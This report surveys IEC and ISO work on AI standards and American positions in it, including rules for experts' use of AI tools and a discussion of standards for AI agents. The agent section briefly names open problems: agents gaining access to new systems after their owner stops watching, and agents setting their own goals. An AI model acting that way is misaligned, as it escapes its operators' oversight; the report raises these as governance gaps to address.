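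In *Development of SRD 63416* (2022), Hajime Yamada, who led Japan's delegation to SyC AAL, attributed the need for the work to population ageing. He cited United Nations figures showing that people aged 65 or over outnumbered children under five for the first time in 2018. By 2050 the older group is expected to number 1.5 billion, more than the 1.3 billion people aged 15 to 24. He presented assisted living partly as a way to reduce the burden of long-term care. This creates an ethical problem, since a system that saves staff time may also reduce human contact.

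SRD 63416 shows that an IEC committee could publish a document on AI ethics without the permanent advisory body that SEG 10 wanted. However, SyC AAL had an easier task because it was writing about one group of users and a limited range of products, whereas ACES would have advised every committee.

UL, the American testing and standards organisation, administered the US TAG for SyC AAL at the time of ANSI's list. No American vote or comment on SRD 63416, or on the medical, nuclear and functional safety documents, appears to be public.

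### Requirements and information

A manufacturer can claim to comply with a document only if it contains requirements. The main documents in the four sectors divide as follows:

| Document | Subject | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC PAS 63621 | Data for medical AI | Published 2025 | Requirements |
| IEC 63450 | Testing medical AI | Draft for vote, 2026 | Requirements |
| IEC 63521 | Evaluating medical AI | Committee draft, 2025 | Evaluation process |
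| IEC 63524 | Testing lung-image software | Enquiry draft, 2025 | Test methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 | AI and functional safety | In preparation | Requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440-2 and -3 | AI and functional safety | In preparation | Guidance and examples |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published 2024 | Information |
| IEC TR 63468 | AI in nuclear facilities | Published 2023 | Information |
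| IEC SRD 63416 | Ethics in assisted living | Published 2023 | Information |

PAS 63621 is the only published document in the table that sets requirements. The medical field is probably ahead because many AI-enabled devices are already on sale and their manufacturers need evidence to show regulators. Strict regulation alone would not explain the difference, since nuclear plants are also closely regulated.

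The documents that set requirements also differ in how specific they are. IEC 63521 defines a process, so two manufacturers could both follow it and reach different levels of performance. IEC 63524 is closer to a traditional product test because it covers one kind of software with a well-defined task. Laboratories should find it easier to apply, but the IEC would need many such documents to cover medical AI as a whole.

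Technical reports can influence later rules even though they contain no requirements. TS 22440 builds on TR 5469, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted TR 5469 without changes as an Indian Standard in June 2024. An American TAG that ignores a technical report because it has no requirements may therefore find the same concepts in a later draft that has them.

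## Board decisions on AI and the positions the United States has taken

The sector committees write standards for products that contain AI. Since 2024 the IEC's two boards have mainly dealt with how committees may use AI tools in their own work and what AI means for the IEC's certification systems. Americans take part in both discussions, but most of what is publicly known about their views comes from federal officials and individual members of the USNC.

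### Rules for using AI in committee work

In June 2024 ad hoc group 96, a temporary SMB group on the governance of AI, gave the SMB a first draft of a guide to using AI. Mike Wood of Australia and Ian Verhappen of Canada presented the work. According to IEC's record of the meeting, SMB members had eleven days to comment before a working draft went to the committees. The SMB wanted a published version by October and asked for the CAB's views so that the certification systems could use the guide too.

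The October 2024 version, IEC (2024), covers every officer and expert in the IEC's technical work. Its main rules are:

- Experts may use AI for ideas and research, but they must check the sources.
- They may not use AI as a substitute for attending, participating or making decisions.
- They may not put AI-generated text or images into IEC content unless the IEC Secretariat provides the tool and permits the use.
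- They may not enter IEC copyrighted works, personal data or confidential information into a tool that the Secretariat has not licensed.
- They should check the output of the Secretariat's own tools and report possible misuse.

A licence held by an expert or an employer does not count, because the rights it gives may not extend to the IEC. An American engineer who pasted a committee draft into a company chatbot to get a summary would therefore break the rules, even if the company's contract kept the text private.

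The guide sets no penalties of its own. It interprets the IEC's code of conduct, which participants must follow and which takes precedence if the two conflict. Enforcement is likely to depend on honesty, since a committee can't reliably tell whether a chatbot wrote an expert's paragraph. The SMB's own practice had been looser. The record of its June 2024 meeting includes a slide with a picture labelled as AI-generated and credited to Bing. Four months later, the guide would have required the picture to be made with a tool provided by the Secretariat.

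At the same June meeting, the SMB set up a joint task force with ISO's Technical Management Board. The task force maintains the guide, collects feedback from committees and coordinates trials of AI tools. Wood became the IEC's co-convenor, and the other IEC members came from Canada, Italy, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States (Hae Choe). The record does not include the positions any of them took.

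ISO already had separate guidance for its committees, under similar headings. A joint Version 2.0 replaced the separate guidance in 2026. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) announced it to American participants on 29 June, four days after the SMB met in Madrid. USNC Current lists the decisions from that meeting without describing them, so it is unclear whether the board discussed the new version there.

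In Version 2.0, IEC and ISO sort AI tools by who provides them:

| Use | Expert's own tool | Tool licensed by a national member | Tool licensed by ISO or the IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, translating or transcribing meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editing a draft standard for clarity | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Creating or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
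| Translating a draft to understand it | No | Maybe | Yes |

The middle column matters most to the USNC, which could license a tool for American experts. It would first have to check that the tool complies with copyright law and handles confidential material securely, and that the supplier will not train models on what users enter. The "maybe" entries depend on trials and later decisions about how to govern these tools.

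The restriction on translation will affect some countries more than others. Drafts usually circulate in English, so an American expert loses little, but an expert in Japan or Brazil who relied on a free translation tool must now wait for a licensed one or work without one.

It is also unclear whether a committee may use a licensed tool to write new requirements. The table's entry on draft text covers editing, while its entry on charts also covers creating them. But the table is only illustrative, and a general rule allows AI-generated text from approved tools "as permitted". A committee that wanted AI to produce a first draft would probably have to ask the Secretariat.

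The rules on recording are more precise. A committee secretary may use AI to record a meeting for the minutes if the secretary tells everyone at the start and nobody objects. Any participant can have the recording switched off while speaking. This option may help delegates who want to explore a compromise before their national committee has agreed to it.

The reading list also changed. The 2024 version recommended government policies from several jurisdictions, including the EU's AI Act, draft Chinese rules and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Version 2.0 lists only three SC 42 publications.

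### AI in the certification systems

The CAB had its own task force on AI. At a meeting in New Delhi in September 2025, the board approved the task force's three recommendations, which appear in IEC's *List of decisions from CAB meeting 58* (2025). One concerned the AIQI Consortium, an outside group. The CAB asked for a way to monitor the consortium's activities but decided, without giving reasons, not to seek full or observer membership "at this time".

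The other two recommendations concerned ISO/IEC 42007, a standard that SC 42 is developing for people who design certification schemes for AI systems. A certification scheme sets out what a laboratory tests, who may issue a certificate and when a product needs rechecking. This is fairly simple for a kettle, because later units should match the tested sample. But an AI product may receive a new model after certification, so its scheme has to specify whether the certificate still applies.

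The CAB asked its secretariat how to nominate a representative to the project. It also called on testing and certification specialists to join through their national committees. The IEC runs four certification systems, and a framework written without experience from those systems might be difficult to use in them. An American laboratory that answered the call would have to join through INCITS, which runs the US group for SC 42, rather than through the USNC.

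In March 2026 the CAB moved the subject to Working Group 19, on digital transformation. IEC's *List of the decision taken at the CAB meeting 59* (2026) describes the task as investigating "the application and use of AI" as it may apply to the certification systems. This could mean certifying products that contain AI, or using AI in certification work, such as checking test reports. Under the terms of reference approved six months earlier, the group monitors developments, reports to the CAB and makes recommendations. The CAB has therefore asked for advice on AI but has not committed to a new certification scheme.

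American manufacturers and laboratories have different interests in such a scheme, because manufacturers would pay laboratories to test their AI products. Mike Leibowitz works for NEMA, a trade association of electrical manufacturers, and is secretary of the USNC's group for the IECEE certification system. While recruiting members in USNC Current, he names AI as one of the new product categories on which he wants to hear more from manufacturers. He complains that outside testing can delay products and raise costs, and argues that more manufacturers are needed to balance the influence of laboratories. Both belong to the USNC, which would have to reconcile their interests before taking a position in the CAB.

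### Federal policy and ANSI's strategy

Federal agencies participate in the USNC, but federal policy does not automatically become the committee's position. In 2023 the government adopted a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies, including AI and machine learning. Morrow (2023) presented the strategy in *USG National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that coordinates government work on standards.

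The presentation treats standards as a matter of economic competition and national security, and describes the future of American innovation as "at risk". It calls on the United States to keep participating and to uphold the integrity of international standards with "likeminded partners and allies".

Integrity could mean fair procedures, such as open participation and decisions on technical grounds. The IEC's rules are already meant to ensure this, and the United States could defend them alongside any country. Integrity could also mean preventing rival countries from shaping the results. That would be harder in the IEC, where a group of allies might block a standard but would often need votes from outside the group to pass one.

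ANSI has its own strategy, the *United States Standards Strategy 2025*, which aims for a larger and better-informed standards workforce. The USNC's committee for young professionals is preparing a new training programme to match that aim. This could eventually give the United States more experts to send to AI projects, but it does not determine the positions they would argue for.

### Americans in international posts

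Americans hold the two main administrative posts in SC 42. JTC 1 appointed the chair, Wael William Diab, when it proposed the subcommittee at a meeting in Vladivostok. The SMB and ISO's Technical Management Board considered the proposal in November 2017, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Choe's place on the joint task force is a smaller role but closer to the IEC's own boards.

These posts give Americans early knowledge of new work and some influence over how it proceeds. They are weak evidence of a US position, because a chair is expected to serve the whole committee and cannot simply follow instructions from home. A representative on the SMB or the CAB presents a national view, but the published decisions seldom record it.

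Even the USNC's own members may know little about these representatives. In summer 2026, USNC Current announced a series of profiles explaining who the representatives are and what they do.

### An American proposal on AI agents

The same issue contains the fullest recent American discussion of AI standards connected with the USNC, an article by Muhammad Ali, Kate Lipinski and Emmi Bane of the computer company HP. It discusses AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Ali sits on the TMC, which prepares US positions for the SMB, so the article shows how at least one member of that committee thinks. It is not a USNC position, and the newsletter carries a disclaimer that authors' opinions are their own.

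Ali, Lipinski and Bane begin with the problem of definition. They combine a definition from a Chinese government document of May 2026 with one from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook. The Chinese definition describes a system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The textbook's covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it.

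One part is much broader than the other. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches on the heating, so it is an agent in the broad, textbook sense, although it has no memory and makes no plans. If an IEC committee adopted the broad definition, rules for AI agents could apply to products that have been on sale for decades. Under the narrow one, manufacturers might argue over how much memory or autonomy a product needs before the rules apply.

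SC 42 had not started a separate project on agents when the article appeared. It was extending existing standards instead, including the one that defines AI terms. Much of the other work was taking place outside ISO and the IEC. Suppose an agent manages a home battery and buys electricity from a supplier's agent:

1. The two agents need a common format for their messages. Ecma International, an industry standards body, has published one, and a foundation within the Linux Foundation maintains another, called Agent2Agent.
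2. The supplier's website needs to know which agent it is dealing with. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet protocols, is working on ways for automated visitors to identify themselves.
3. The owner needs to know whether the agent performs well. IEEE is developing performance measures for agents.
4. The company that runs the agent needs a way to supervise it. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, but Ali, Lipinski and Bane question how far it suits the certification of systems that include agents.

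An IEC committee would still handle the battery's electrical safety. The article does not discuss the IEC's sector committees, even though it appeared in the USNC's newsletter.

Several problems remain unsolved. If the two agents together make a harmful decision, it may be unclear who is responsible. An agent may also request access to a new system while it is running, after its owner has stopped watching. Ali, Lipinski and Bane also point to unexpected behaviour that can arise when many agents interact, and to agents that set their own goals. They want the standards community to address such gaps without duplicating existing work or taking over protocols that open-source groups can handle better.

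Kevin Clark's article in the same issue concerns the informal link between the US groups for quantum technologies and information technology. Clark wants the groups to develop a national agenda for "quantum AI", which includes running AI on quantum computers and using AI to design them. He reports faster progress in AI-assisted design, and expects quantum AI to remain experimental for another five to ten years. He therefore expects benchmarks and expert reviews to come before standards.

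The link's two representatives would follow subjects ranging from cloud computing to brain-computer interfaces. They could pass on news about overlapping projects but could hardly coordinate the technical work in all these fields. Clark is also the international quantum committee's liaison to JTC 1, so he is promoting an arrangement close to his own role.

### The debate over industry-led standards

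Ali, Lipinski and Bane favour standards that are voluntary, global, industry-led and based on consensus. Their main argument is that companies may adopt incompatible systems and the public may lose trust if standards bodies act too slowly, but that acting too quickly may lock in an immature design. Open-source groups can try out a protocol and change it before a formal committee adopts it. Leibowitz makes a related case for involving manufacturers early, because they know whether a requirement is realistic and leaves room for new designs.

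IEC figures support the concern about delay. In June 2024 about 65% of its publications had taken less than three years to develop, and the proportion was stagnating, according to the IEC's record of that month's SMB meeting. Three years is a long time in the development of AI agents. In July 2026 ANSI promoted discussions on using AI, faster reviews and fast-track procedures to speed up standards work. But faster drafting will have a limited effect because national committees still need time to study a draft and vote.

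A faster process is also harder for organizations with few staff. Mariah Dixon, Samuel Lum, Jillian Mammino and Cassie Williams, who work with the USNC's young professionals, write in USNC Current that a newcomer can take years to become effective at leading groups or proposing standards. Large companies can pay an employee to learn, but a consumer group or a small manufacturer often cannot, and it has even less time to find an expert when the process speeds up.

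This makes it harder to challenge the purpose of a product. Zeger, Wacks and Schoechle did so in their letter to SEG 10, when they asked whose interests autonomous systems in the home would serve. Companies that plan to sell such systems have little reason to put that question on a committee's agenda, but they have good reasons to work on compatibility and safety, since both can help sales. Industry leadership will therefore probably work better for setting message formats than for deciding which tasks an agent should never perform.

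Avoiding duplication has wide support in the IEC. It saves experts from having to make the same argument in several committees. In June 2024 the SMB rejected a JTC 1 proposal for a new subcommittee on information technology for smart cities, because other IEC and ISO groups already worked on the subject. It set up a joint group to find a better structure and gave the United States one of the IEC's four seats on it.

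For AI agents, though, dividing the work can leave nobody responsible for the behaviour of the whole system, even if each organisation handles its part well. Countries also lose influence when the work moves to bodies where they do not vote as countries. American technology companies may be comfortable with that because they can send engineers to those bodies directly. A smaller country without such companies may prefer the IEC, where its vote counts as much as the United States' vote.
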